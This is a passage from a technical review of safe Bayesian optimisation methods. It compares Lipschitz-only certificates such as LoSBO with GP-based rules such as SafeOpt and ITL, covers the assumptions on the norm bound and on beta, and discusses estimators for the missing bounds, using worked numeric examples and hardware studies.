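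Those experiments used 10 random seeds for each artificial problem and 25 for the simulated drone. ISE did poorly on the two-parameter problem because it kept expanding without regard to utility. The hypothetical-measurement version of SafeOpt did poorly on the one-parameter problem, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to it looking only one step ahead. They also tried a version of ITL that gives more weight to targets more likely to be the best. It converged faster on the two-parameter problem and more slowly where expansion was difficult.

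### Which points the theorems promise to reach

When Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, the proof that the search certifies everything in the Lipschitz reachable set as safe no longer applied. Both information-based approaches have convergence proofs, but each proof is for a set specific to that approach rather than the Lipschitz reachable set.

In Hübotter and colleagues' definition, a point x′ is reachable from S in one step if

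g(x′) − β(η_S(x′) + ε) ≥ h.

This condition contains a mistake. The proof treats β(η_S(x′) + ε) as the width of the confidence interval, but the interval extends β standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the irreducible part should count twice. With that correction, the condition is

g(x′) − β(2η_S(x′) + ε) ≥ h.

The difference matters in the earlier example of two neighbours half a length scale apart, where even perfect knowledge of g(x) could not certify x′. In that example, β = 2 and η = 0.47 at x′. If g is also 1 at x′ and ε is negligible, the original condition gives 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, so x′ wrongly counts as reachable.

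The next table shows how far the first step from x extends if g equals 1 throughout the area and ε is negligible. Distances are in length scales.

| Definition of reachable | Distance from x |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz, L = 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Lipschitz, L = 10 | 0.10 |
| GP lower bound after an exact reading at x | 0.47 |
| Transductive, as published | 0.54 |
| Transductive, corrected | 0.25 |

Neither kind of set always contains the other. If the user knows a tight Lipschitz constant L, the Lipschitz theorem guarantees points that the transductive theorem does not. If L is loose, the reverse is true. The corrected distance is shorter than the GP's actual reach because the theorem has to allow for a GP mean that is too low.

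The reachable set in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* has a more serious problem. A point counts as reachable only if every well-behaved GP (one whose intervals contain the true function) certifies it. The definition doesn't limit how much data these GPs can have, and the theoretical β grows without limit as data accumulate. For example, a GP could have a million tests at one unsafe setting before it has any in the safe set. Those early tests cannot certify x′, but they increase β. With enough of them, β becomes so large that any remaining uncertainty at x′ pushes the lower bound below the threshold. For most common kernels some uncertainty always remains, so in a typical problem the reachable set shrinks to the seed, and the theorem guarantees nothing beyond it. With a constant β, as in the paper's experiments, the set can be larger, but the guarantee that every test in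 the run is safe no longer applies.

Hübotter and colleagues avoid this by using the largest β that occurs before the number of tests reaches their bound. Their reachable set can still shrink when greater accuracy is required, because a smaller ε in the transductive theorem requires more tests and therefore a larger β. The Lipschitz reachable set only grows or stays the same as the required accuracy increases.

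The GP-based sets have a clear advantage over the Lipschitz set in that they can include points across an unsafe gap, because a GP can combine many readings on one side to certify a point on the other. Hübotter and colleagues report an experiment in which ITL got past a local barrier that stopped SafeOpt. Certifying a point across a gap depends heavily on the kernel, because the search has no measurements from the gap itself.

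They also compare the points that each method tries to reach. SafeOpt's possible new points are those that some safe point could certify through L. ITL's are all uncertified points whose own upper bound is at or above the threshold. According to a lemma, the second group always contains the first if both methods have the same safe set. The proof does not establish this, because it uses the upper bound at a safe point x in place of the upper bound at the new point x′. Suppose the threshold is 0, x has an upper bound of 1.4, x′ is 0.5 away and L = 2. SafeOpt then counts x′ as reachable, since 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 is positive. If nearby data have already given x′ an interval of −0.3 to −0.1, ITL rightly excludes it. The counterexample weakens the lemma but not the case for ITL, because SafeOpt would be pursuing a point that is already unsafe according to the GP.

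Hübotter and colleagues suggest that adding a known Lipschitz constant to ITL would make its reachable set strictly larger than SafeOpt's, but they leave the details to future work. The combined rule described earlier supports only a weaker claim, because after one reading with L = 1.5 it reached no farther than the Lipschitz rule.

### Constraints with a known safe direction

None of these theorems bounds the average utility over all tests, including those made to expand the safe set. GoOSE comes closest, but its guarantee leaves out up to t* safety measurements. A stronger result is possible when the experimenter knows in which direction safety decreases. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett maximise a function that increases with one variable, the safety variable, and must stay below a ceiling. They bound the regret, which is the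 total shortfall in utility over the run, and show that the search approximately finds the whole safety boundary.

Suppose a researcher wants the strongest muscle response f(s, x) that does not exceed a ceiling c, where s is the stimulation current and x is the choice of electrodes. The safety function is then g = c − f, with h = 0. For every x, the response rises with the current, zero current is safe, and the strongest available current would push the response above the ceiling. For each x, the search finds the highest current at which the upper bound on the response is at most c, or uses zero if there is none. It then tests the x with the widest interval at that current.

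Every test is safe as long as the intervals contain the true response, because either the upper bound is at most c or the current is zero. If the current can vary continuously, the upper bound at a tested nonzero current equals c. The true response is at least the lower bound, so it falls short of c by at most the interval's width. The same limit applies at zero current, where the upper bound is above c.

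The squared widths at the tested points add up to at most C₁β²γ, by the argument in StageOpt's convergence proof. The average shortfall over T tests is therefore at most

√(C₁β²γ/T).

With the earlier values of β = 3, γ = 20 and C₁ = 1.33, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after about 24,000 tests. This is the same as the smaller bound for expansion in general, but it covers utility as well as safety and counts every test from the first. It needs no Lipschitz constant.

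The rule also finds the boundary for every choice of electrodes. In at least one of the first T tests, the widest interval among the candidates must be no wider than the bound on the average. At that test, the response at the selected current is within that distance of the ceiling for every x. Because the response rises with the current, all lower currents are safe, and the search cannot have missed a second safe range at higher currents. Unsafe gaps between values of x do not matter either, because zero current is a safe starting point for each x.

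The guarantee on utility depends on the best settings being at the safety limit. If a moderate current gave the most useful movement and a stronger one only caused discomfort, this rule would keep testing near the limit, where the results are poor.

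## The norm bound behind the confidence intervals, and safety from a Lipschitz bound alone

A search that certifies points with the GP alone does not need L, but its confidence intervals must still contain the true function. Their width depends on the scaling factor β_t, and the formulas for β_t that guarantee valid intervals use the norm bound B. SafeOpt and StageOpt depend on B too, because each of their Lipschitz steps starts from a GP lower bound.

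Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with κ = 1, the threshold is 0, and the only measurement is a noise-free reading of 1 at x. A quarter of a length scale away, the GP mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.25. With β = 2, the lower bound at that point is 0.48, so the GP-only rule certifies it. If the true function has norm 2 or less, its value there is at least 0.54. If its norm can be as large as 10, the value can be as low as −1.48. Both kinds of function fit the reading exactly, so the engineer cannot tell from the data whether the certificate is correct.

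### What happens when β is fixed

Fiedler and colleagues found that published implementations replace the theoretical β_t with a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on their drone, Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4 for GoSafeOpt. A constant that ignores B does not guarantee safety. Engineers cannot find a good constant by trial and error either, because safety has to hold from the first test.

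Fiedler and colleagues tested how often intervals with β = 2 miss the function. They generated 100 functions of one parameter, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise level. On average, the interval missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, about 4,450, which would occur only if the intervals missed in every data set for some functions and in none for the rest. The intervals must therefore have been reliable for many functions and nearly always wrong for some others.

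They then ran complete searches on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm per function. Real-β-SafeOpt is their name for the original SafeOpt with a properly calculated β_t, which they update after every test using B, δ = 0.01 and the data so far. LoSBO, their own method, certifies points without using the GP. The final score is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the true maximum.

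| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

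SafeOpt had a valid Lipschitz constant in these runs, about 10% above the true one, so a correct L does not make up for a β that is too small. If the lower bound at x is above the function's true value there, the ball around x is too large even if L is accurate.

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs across functions was below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst one more than 13% of runs were unsafe. An engineer with only one machine needs the guarantee to hold for that machine's function.

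The correct B prevented all violations in a million runs, but almost a third of those runs never started. A rough calculation shows why. With κ = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound at the seed after one reading is 0.2 below the mean for β = 2, 1.3 below it for B = 10, and 2.3 below it for B = 20. If the seed's margin is smaller than this gap, the search cannot certify any neighbour until it has measured the seed repeatedly.

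The final scores understate how much this caution limits the search. With B = 20, the average score was 77% although 68% of runs never started. Even if every other run had found the maximum, those that never started would have averaged about 66%. Many seeds were therefore already good settings, which is not typical of a machine that needs tuning.

Fiedler and colleagues also ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long, and again found violations. The failure rates they report for this test are inconsistent, because the average over all functions is higher than the rate for the worst function. The violations still show that a correct B does not protect against a wrong kernel.

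### Why B is hard to know

Fiedler and colleagues knew the norm in these experiments because they had constructed the functions. They argue that engineers currently cannot derive a numerical bound on the norm from what they know about a real machine. There are several formulas for the norm, but most require exact values of the function. The ones that a computer can evaluate usually give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound.

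For kernels that depend only on the distance between points, there is a formula in terms of frequencies. In one dimension it is

‖g‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |ĝ(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω,

where ĝ(ω) is the strength of the oscillation in g at frequency ω, and k̂(ω) is the same quantity for the kernel. Smooth kernels contain little high-frequency oscillation, so dividing by k̂(ω) gives any rapid oscillation in g a very large weight.

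Consider a small ripple, a · cos(ωx) · exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)). Under the squared exponential kernel, its norm is exactly

(a/κ) · √cosh(ω²ℓ²).

Suppose the ripple's height a is one hundredth of the amplitude κ, which is well below the noise in most experiments. Its norm is about 1 if its wavelength is two length scales, 46 at 1.5 length scales, and 2.6 million at one. An engineer looking at a graph of the safety function would not notice any of these ripples, but the last two would invalidate a bound of B = 10.

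The same ripples hardly affect the Lipschitz constant L. Even the shortest has a slope of at most about 0.06κ/ℓ. This supports the view that L, unlike B, describes something an engineer can observe.

B depends on the kernel as well as on the machine. Under the Matérn kernel used for the drone, the ripple with a wavelength of 1.5 length scales has a norm of 0.045 instead of 46. Under the squared exponential kernel, some functions have no finite norm, so no value of B is large enough. One example is a bump with the same shape as the kernel but 0.7 times its width. If an engineer slightly overestimates the length scale, there may therefore be no valid B.

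Choosing a very large B as a precaution does not work either, because the search may then never start. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say which values of B count as very large without some idea of the true norm.

### Certifying points from single readings

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the GP from the safety rule. It assumes that L is a valid Lipschitz constant and that the error in a reading is never larger than a known noise bound E. After a test at x returns the reading y, LoSBO adds every point x′ that satisfies

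y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Points already in the safe set stay there. The rule resembles SafeOpt's, with y − E in place of the GP lower bound. The proof that x′ is safe takes one line:

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, and the second holds because the reading is at most E above the true value. If both assumptions are true, every test is safe with certainty.

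LoSBO still uses a GP to choose which safe point to test next, as SafeOpt does. A bad kernel or a small β can waste tests but cannot make a test unsafe, so engineers can adjust β or refit the kernel during a run. Doing this in SafeOpt would invalidate its guarantee.

The assumptions can be relaxed without changing the proof. The noise bound may differ between settings or change over time, and any known limit on how far g can fall over a given distance can replace L · d. Fiedler and colleagues let the user set E to the real noise bound or, as in their experiments, to twice that value. With the real bound, a point that is only just safe may return a reading below the threshold, and an operator might stop the machine unnecessarily. With the doubled value, every reading at a certified point is at or above the threshold.

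Gaussian noise is unbounded, so strictly speaking it violates LoSBO's assumption. A simple remedy is to choose E large enough that the noise is unlikely to exceed it during the run. With 100 tests, one safety function and E = 3.3σ, there is less than a 5% chance that any reading is too high by more than E. The guarantee is then probabilistic again, but it still doesn't depend on B. An engineer can estimate the noise safely by repeating a test at the seed, provided the noise is similar elsewhere. L can't be measured as safely, because the steepest part of the function may lie outside the safe region.

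The next table compares the certificates for a point whose true value is 1.0, with κ = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In this example, the first reading is exactly 1.0, and the ten readings have an average of 1.0 and a typical maximum of 1.15.

| Certificate | Lower bound after one reading | After ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| GP with a valid β for B = 10 | −0.33 | 0.57 |
| GP with β = 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
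| LoSBO with E = 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

LoSBO's bound is almost as high as the bound from β = 2 and, unlike that bound, has a valid guarantee. The GP with a valid β needs many more readings to reach the same level. This explains much of the difference between LoSBO and Real-β-SafeOpt in the experiments.

LoSBO also uses the data less efficiently because it does not average readings. Repeating a measurement at the same point helps only if the new reading is higher than all the earlier ones. LoSBO also does not combine readings from different points, whereas a GP does.

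### No guarantee that the safe set keeps growing

In SafeOpt, once the confidence interval at an expander is narrow enough, its lower bound certifies the next point as safe, and the convergence proof relies on this. In LoSBO, a narrow GP interval does not certify any point as safe. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration guarantee no longer applies. They suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they did not find one in their experiments.

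For example, suppose g(x) = 1.0, the point x′ is 0.45 away, L = 2 and h = 0. LoSBO would certify x′ if a reading at x gave y − E of at least 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. But with β = 2 the GP may be overconfident and give x an interval of 0.70 to 0.88. Even the upper end is too low to certify x′, so x does not count as an expander. If x is not a possible maximiser either, LoSBO will not test it, and the safe set may stop growing.

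Fiedler and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because an engineer who sees poor exploration can increase β. In SafeOpt, the same change would also shrink the set of points certified as safe. The argument is reasonable, but the engineer first has to notice that the search has stalled rather than finished.

Their main comparison gave each run only 20 tests. LoSBO found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt for both squared exponential and Matérn kernels, even though Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct norm. But both methods used a Lipschitz constant L that the researchers had calculated from the true function and increased by 10%. L was therefore almost exactly right, and the comparison doesn't show how LoSBO performs when an engineer has to guess it. A guess several times too high would slow LoSBO severely.

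### Searching without a grid

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a finite grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. LoS-GP-UCB, from the same paper, avoids the grid by using the shape of LoSBO's safe set. Apart from the seed, this set is a union of balls, one around each tested point whose reading y was high enough, so 100 tests give at most about 100 balls. Each ball has radius (y − E − h)/L.

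The algorithm searches each ball for the highest GP upper bound on utility, using an ordinary gradient method from several starting points. It then tests the best point it finds. It does not calculate expanders. The searches in different balls are independent, so they can run in parallel.

LoS-GP-UCB resembles Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck at a local optimum in tests by Sui and colleagues. But on functions of one parameter, LoS-GP-UCB did only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that β = 2 encouraged enough exploration.

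They also tested it on standard functions of two, six and ten parameters, with 100 runs of 100 tests each. There they compared it only with random sampling from the same starting points. The results show that the method runs in ten dimensions, but not whether it is better than other safe methods designed for many parameters.

### A one-dimensional method with the same rule

Lipschitz bounds have a longer history outside Bayesian optimisation. *Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a safe search over one parameter that uses no GP. Like StageOpt, the search first expands the safe region and then optimises inside it.

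The method requires every noisy reading, not just the true value, to stay above the threshold. Its rule therefore subtracts twice the noise bound, which is the same as LoSBO's rule with the doubled value of E. To expand, the method tests both ends of the current safe interval and moves each end outwards by the margin divided by L.

Near the boundary, an unlucky low reading can stop the expansion, so LoSBO repeats the test up to a fixed number of times, 15 in the experiments. It stops repeating earlier if two readings at the same point differ by almost twice the noise bound, because the higher reading must then be close to the highest possible one and further repeats could hardly improve the certificate.

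In the second stage, the method uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the function from above throughout the safe region, and evaluates the function where this bound is highest. It also reports which parts of the region cannot contain the maximum. Sergeyev and colleagues tested the method on 18 functions, again with L and the noise bound known. It would be hard to extend to many parameters, because the safe region would no longer be a set of intervals with two ends each.

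### Tuning a real car

In the first hardware test of the LoSBO rule, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025, *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*) tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra that drove itself around a test track at up to about 55 km/h. They extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L_i and E_i. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and recover from a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre without turning faster than 0.2 radians per second, a limit meant to detect oscillation.

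For the simulations, Menn and colleagues chose L by evaluating a grid of settings and combining the results with their knowledge of the controller. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, they used 10 for the path error and 3 for the turning rate. On the real car, they chose L from expert knowledge and the simulations, using 4 and 1.5, respectively, when tuning one parameter, and 10 and 1.5 when tuning three.

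The constant for the turning rate was therefore half as large on the real car as in the simulations. The margin for this constraint can never exceed 0.2, so a certificate could reach at most 0.07 of a parameter's range in the simulations (L = 3) and 0.13 on the car (L = 1.5). Menn and colleagues may have had good reasons for the smaller value, but the change shows that choosing the constant is still a matter of judgement.

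The first run tuned one parameter in 15 tests and improved the controller's score by 70%. The second tuned three parameters in 13 tests and improved on its own starting point by about 28%. No test violated a constraint, even though faults in the communication protocol corrupted some of the measurements. Menn and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is robust. But the guarantee assumes that no reading is wrong by more than E. If a corrupted reading was too high by more than that, the guarantee did not cover the certificates based on it.

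In 100 simulated runs per setting, neither the new method nor multi-constraint SafeOpt violated any constraint, and the basic versions of the two performed similarly. The study therefore shows that the Lipschitz-only rule is practical on a car, but not that it was safer there than SafeOpt would have been.

The paper's printed formula for the safe set also contains a mistake. It applies the latest reading to every point in the safe set instead of only to the tested point, so a high reading in the middle of the safe region would certify points beyond its edge as safe. The proof uses the correct version.

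### Is L or B easier to know?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that L is the more reasonable assumption because it has a clear meaning, as the most the safety function can change per unit change in a setting. Control engineers already work with such sensitivities and with bounded noise. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a follow-up for that audience, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They maintain that engineers still have no reliable way to bound the norm, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether L is known well enough.

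Berkenkamp and colleagues, by contrast, dropped L because they found a kernel easier to specify. Turchetta and colleagues also considered L hard to estimate. However, this compares L with a kernel, not with the norm bound B. The GP-only experiments used a kernel and a fixed β rather than a known B.

Knowing B is logically a stronger assumption than knowing L. For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, one can calculate a valid L from B, but a valid L does not bound the norm. LoSBO therefore assumes less about the function than SafeOpt does, although it assumes more about the noise. The L calculated from B is usually far too large to be useful, so in practice an engineer needs separate knowledge of the slope.

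Fixed β also has a better defence than the published guarantees. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention that similar results hold without B if the function is a random draw from the GP prior. Under that assumption, the GP's probabilities for the value at the next test point are correct, however the search chose that point. With β = 3 and a lower bound at or above the threshold, the probability that the point is unsafe is at most 0.135%. Over 30 tests with one constraint, the total risk is at most about 4%. With β = 2, the limits are 2.3% per test and 68% over 30 tests, although the real risk is lower because many tests are well inside the safe region.

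This defence limits the average risk over all the functions that are plausible under the prior, so the risk for a particular machine may be much higher. It also requires the right kernel, amplitude and length scale. Stenger and colleagues report that the safety of these methods depends heavily on such values, and cite a race-car study in which wrong values led to violations. They add that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

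A Lipschitz constant from a simulation has a similar weakness. Simulations are often least accurate near instability, where a small change in a setting can cause a very large change in the result. If the simulation misses a steep drop, L is too small, and LoSBO may certify unsafe points without the error showing up in its noise bound or its GP. L is probably easier to justify than the norm bound for a machine with a good simulation and no sudden instabilities, but neither has a firm basis for a patient's response to stimulation, where no such simulation may exist.

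The disagreement continues, though it has softened. The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues has authors from both sides, including Menn and Trimpe, who helped develop LoSBO, and Schoellig, who worked on the GP-only drone experiments. It accepts that fixed values of β often invalidate the guarantee, but says that finding an upper bound on L is "not trivial" and suggests a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. New methods still assume that B is known, including the 2025 scenario-based method by Tokmak and colleagues. The review lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants on drones, drive systems, a Furuta pendulum and legged robots, but its only example of the Lipschitz-only rule on a machine is the car.

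## Estimating the missing bounds from data

An engineer must supply the Lipschitz constant L or the norm bound B before the first test, but can rarely derive either from prior knowledge. One remedy is to estimate them from the measurements collected during the search. These measurements come only from points already certified as safe, but the bound must also hold at points that have not yet been measured.

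### Why observed slopes are not enough

The steepest slope observed so far is only a lower bound on L, and noise weakens that bound. Suppose two readings taken at settings 0.05 apart differ by 0.05. If the readings are exact, L must be at least 1, but if each can be wrong by up to 0.02, the true difference could be as small as 0.01, and L is only certain to be at least 0.2.

Suppose the settings run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a seed at 0 and a safety threshold of 0. The safety function g starts at 1, falls by 0.5 per unit up to x = 0.6, and then falls by 20 per unit. The last safe setting is 0.60, where g = 0.70, and at 0.65 g is −0.30. Every pair of safe settings gives a slope of 0.5. If the engineer doubles this estimate as a precaution and uses L = 1, one accurate measurement at the seed certifies the whole range. To keep 0.65 out of the safe set after a measurement at 0.60, L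 would have to exceed 0.70/0.05 = 14, which is 28 times the slope between any two safe settings.

The engineer can rule out such a function by assuming that the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. If g falls with slope s at x, then at a distance d from x it is at least g(x) − s·d − M·d²/2. But for the same reason, measurements also give only a lower bound on M.

### Estimators from global optimisation

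Strongin's 1973 estimator of L multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring test points by a factor greater than one. Wood and Zhang (1996) sample many random pairs of points in groups, record the steepest slope in each group, and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. They take the upper limit of the fitted distribution as their estimate of L.

Both methods were designed for problems in which the algorithm may test any point. In the example above, Strongin's factor would have to exceed 28. Wood and Zhang's method would find a slope of 0.5 in every safe pair, so it would have no variation to extrapolate from. Bunin (2016), in *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation*, calls the results in this literature "scarce and limited".

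### Physical knowledge and local slopes

*Lipschitz Constants in Experimental Optimization* (Bunin and François, 2016) accepts that no procedure can guarantee a correct constant for a general experimental function. It recommends starting from physical laws where possible. For example, heating the jacket around a chemical reactor also heats the reactor, but by less because some heat is lost. The sensitivity of the reactor temperature to the jacket temperature therefore lies between 0 and 1. Unlike an observed slope, this bound also covers untested temperatures.

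If the engineer has a model with uncertain parameters, Bunin and François set L to the model's steepest slope over all settings and all plausible parameter values. Without a model, they fit a linear or quadratic function to a few measurements and use the uncertainty in its coefficients to estimate L. As data accumulate, they check L against every pair of measurements and raise it, for instance by doubling, until it is consistent with all of them. In the example, this check would first fail after an unsafe test at 0.65, which L should have prevented.

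The strongest evidence for these methods comes from an experiment on a laboratory fuel-cell stack. The optimiser had no theoretical model, but it satisfied both experimental constraints and came close to the best efficiency. Two controller-tuning experiments also succeeded, but they did not test safety because they had no experimental constraints. In six simulated problems with such constraints, violations were rare and small in some, but larger and more frequent in others. Bunin and François observe that consistently large violations were rare, which suggests that the checks eventually correct a poor initial estimate, though this may happen too late for a machine that one bad test could destroy.

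Bunin obtained a cleaner safety record with a more local method. It scales every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and tests two points around a central setting for each parameter, one a distance Δ above it and one a distance Δ below. From these readings it estimates the slope for each parameter i and sets

L_i = |estimated slope| + 6 · σ√2/(2Δ).

Here σ√2/(2Δ) is the standard deviation of the slope estimate. Three of the six standard deviations allow for noise, and the other three allow for a steeper slope around the next centre. If the safety threshold is 0, a tested point can become the next centre only if its reading minus 3σ is at least Δ√(L_1² + L_2² + …). This margin should keep the next round of tests safe.

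Bunin tried the method on three simulated chemical processes with two parameters each, using Δ = 0.05, and recorded no violations. When he removed the safety margin on one of the processes, violations occurred repeatedly. On another, the full method settled in a fairly poor region because the noise and the margins kept it from moving further. The method also needs a known noise level and a starting point whose neighbours are all safe.

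The method works if the slope changes little over a distance of about 2Δ, which is plausible for many smooth chemical processes. It does not protect against the sudden drop in the example. With σ = 0.005 and a centre at 0.55, the estimated slope is about 0.5 and L is 0.92. The setting 0.60 needs a margin of 0.046 and has one of about 0.685. It can therefore become the next centre, and the method then tests 0.65.

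The allowance for a steeper slope also wrongly depends on the sensor noise σ. Reducing σ from 0.005 to 0.0005 lowers the total allowance in L from 0.42 to 0.04, although better sensors do not make the function any less likely to steepen.

### Recent substitutes

Four newer methods have explicit probability guarantees or limits on failures. They differ in what they estimate and in the assumption that they need.

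| Method | What it estimates or adjusts | Main assumption | Safety guarantee | Expansion guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm estimation | Norm bound B | The true norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of simulated functions | Whole run | None |
| Noise scenarios | Size of the noise | The user can simulate the noise and knows B | Stated for the whole run | Yes, but possibly not in finite time |
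| Function scenarios | Range of g at every setting | The true function comes from the same distribution as simulated functions | Each iteration | None |
| Conformal prediction | Scaling factor β | None about g | Share of unsafe tests over the run | None |

### Estimating the norm from random functions

In their paper on kernel spaces, Tokmak and colleagues re-estimate B after every test. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, each a weighted sum of several hundred copies of the kernel. It draws most of the weights at random and chooses the rest so that the function fits the readings, allowing for noise. It then calculates the norm of each function, discards the largest norms (just under 80 of them), and uses the largest remaining norm as B. As a precaution, a neural network trained on artificial functions provides a minimum value for B, but the guarantee does not depend on this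 minimum.

With the settings in the experiments, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 that every test in the run is safe, so the risk that a run includes an unsafe test is at most about 11%. This bound holds with 99% confidence because the set of random functions may be unrepresentative.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. If the readings are exact, the squared norm of each random function is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared norm of the smallest-norm function that fits the readings. The data determine it, and it cannot exceed the true function's squared norm. The second comes from random variation between the readings, and its size depends on the range from which the user draws the weights.

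With 500 kernels of amplitude 1, weights between −1 and 1 and no measurements, the squared norm averages 500/3, so a typical norm is about 13. With weights between −0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.3. Early in the search, choosing the range of the weights is therefore much like choosing B. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that generating the functions this way imposes a prior on the unknown function. The advantage over a fixed B is that the chosen range matters less as measurements fill the domain.

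The estimator set B too low for only two of 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. This is well within the permitted failure rate, but the test was favourable because the functions were also sums of randomly placed kernels, and none had a norm as large as the typical starting value of 13.

The local cubes around tested settings allow faster expansion because a function's norm on part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole. In the example with the sudden drop, a cube that ends at 0.60 contains only the gentle slope, so the search can take long steps inside it. But a cube that extends to 0.65 contains the drop, while all its safe measurements come from the gentle side, so the norm estimated from them can still be too low.

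B also falls partly because the algorithm generates the functions with fewer kernels in smaller cubes, using 50 instead of 500 for a cube of width 0.1 in one dimension. This alone lowers the typical starting norm from about 13 to about 4.

The cubes also weaken the safety guarantee, because the proof treats each region separately. With three cubes around each of 30 tested settings, the search relies on 91 regions, including the whole domain. If each could fail with a probability of up to 0.109, these limits add up to far more than 1, so they give no guarantee for the run as a whole. Failures in overlapping cubes are likely to coincide, so the real risk should be much lower, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

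In experiments, the version with cubes improved the controllers of all six simulated systems without a violation, including the two robots with six and eight parameters on which SafeOpt had made little progress. It also tuned two parameters in the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, and all 30 tests were safe. One safe run on hardware is weak evidence for a guarantee that allows 11% of runs to fail. Tokmak and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the method finds the best reachable setting.

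### Estimating the noise

The December 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues still assumes that B is known, but it replaces the assumption that the noise has a known scale and rarely takes extreme values with the requirement that the user can simulate the noise. The noise may have heavy tails or vary from setting to setting.

Before each test, the algorithm draws many simulated noise values, called scenarios, and uses the largest absolute value as the noise bound. To be 99.9% confident that the noise on a single function stays within the bound with probability 0.9, it needs 71 scenarios at the first test and 158 at the hundredth. The number grows because the confidence must hold for all iterations together. The algorithm then uses the noise bounds to compute β.

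Noise is easier to study than L or B because an engineer can repeat a test at the seed and measure the spread of the readings. But the method is meant partly for noise that changes with the setting, and tests at the seed don't measure the noise at other settings. Extreme values are also rare, so a simulation based on a few dozen readings may miss them.

According to the theorem, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9, at 99.9% confidence, but the proof limits the risk at each iteration separately. If each noise value stayed within its bound with probability exactly 0.9, and the values were independent, all 30 values in a run would do so only 4% of the time. This gap probably matters little for normally distributed noise, because the formula for β needs only the sum of the squared noise values to stay below the sum of the squared bounds. A typical bound is about 2.5 standard deviations,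 so the squared bounds add up to roughly six times as much as the squared noise values.

In a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new method stayed safe while SafeOpt with standard confidence intervals did not. But the standard intervals assumed a noise level of 0.00001, while the true standard deviation at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.11. The comparison therefore shows the danger of badly underestimating noise but does not isolate the effect of heavy tails. The method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm in 200 tests without a violation. Every experiment used a norm bound of 1, which was a guess in the case of the arm.

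### Simulating the whole function

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the same idea to the safety function itself, so neither L nor B is needed. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their weights. At each iteration, the algorithm draws many random functions from this model and adjusts them to fit the readings. The lowest and highest values of these adjusted functions at each setting are the lower and upper bounds there.

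For one function on 1,000 settings, the standard theory requires 21,338 scenarios to contain the true function everywhere with probability 0.9, at 99.9% confidence. In the paper's example, only 41 scenarios determined the bounds. The algorithm therefore uses a newer theorem that lets it count the influential scenarios afterwards. With this theorem, it needed 674 scenarios in its final round and drew 1,877 in total. The bounds were also tighter over most of the range.

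The guarantee assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the scenarios. This is much easier to judge than a norm, because an engineer can plot the simulated functions and see whether they look plausible. The model can also include sudden jumps. In the earlier example, scenarios with steep drops would give low bounds beyond 0.60 and stop the search there, while smooth scenarios would let it continue. But the safe readings fit both models, so the engineer still has to decide in advance whether a sudden drop is possible.

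The paper also notes that, after the readings come in, the adjusted scenarios do not generally follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. The user therefore has to assume at every iteration that the true function follows the adjusted distribution.

The safety theorem covers one iteration at a time. If each iteration is allowed a 10% risk, the limits for 20 iterations add up to 200%, so the theorem provides no assurance about the run as a whole. To limit the total risk to 5% in this way, the user would have to allow only 0.25% per iteration. This limit is 40 times stricter and would require roughly 27,000 scenarios instead of 674, even if the number of influential scenarios did not grow.

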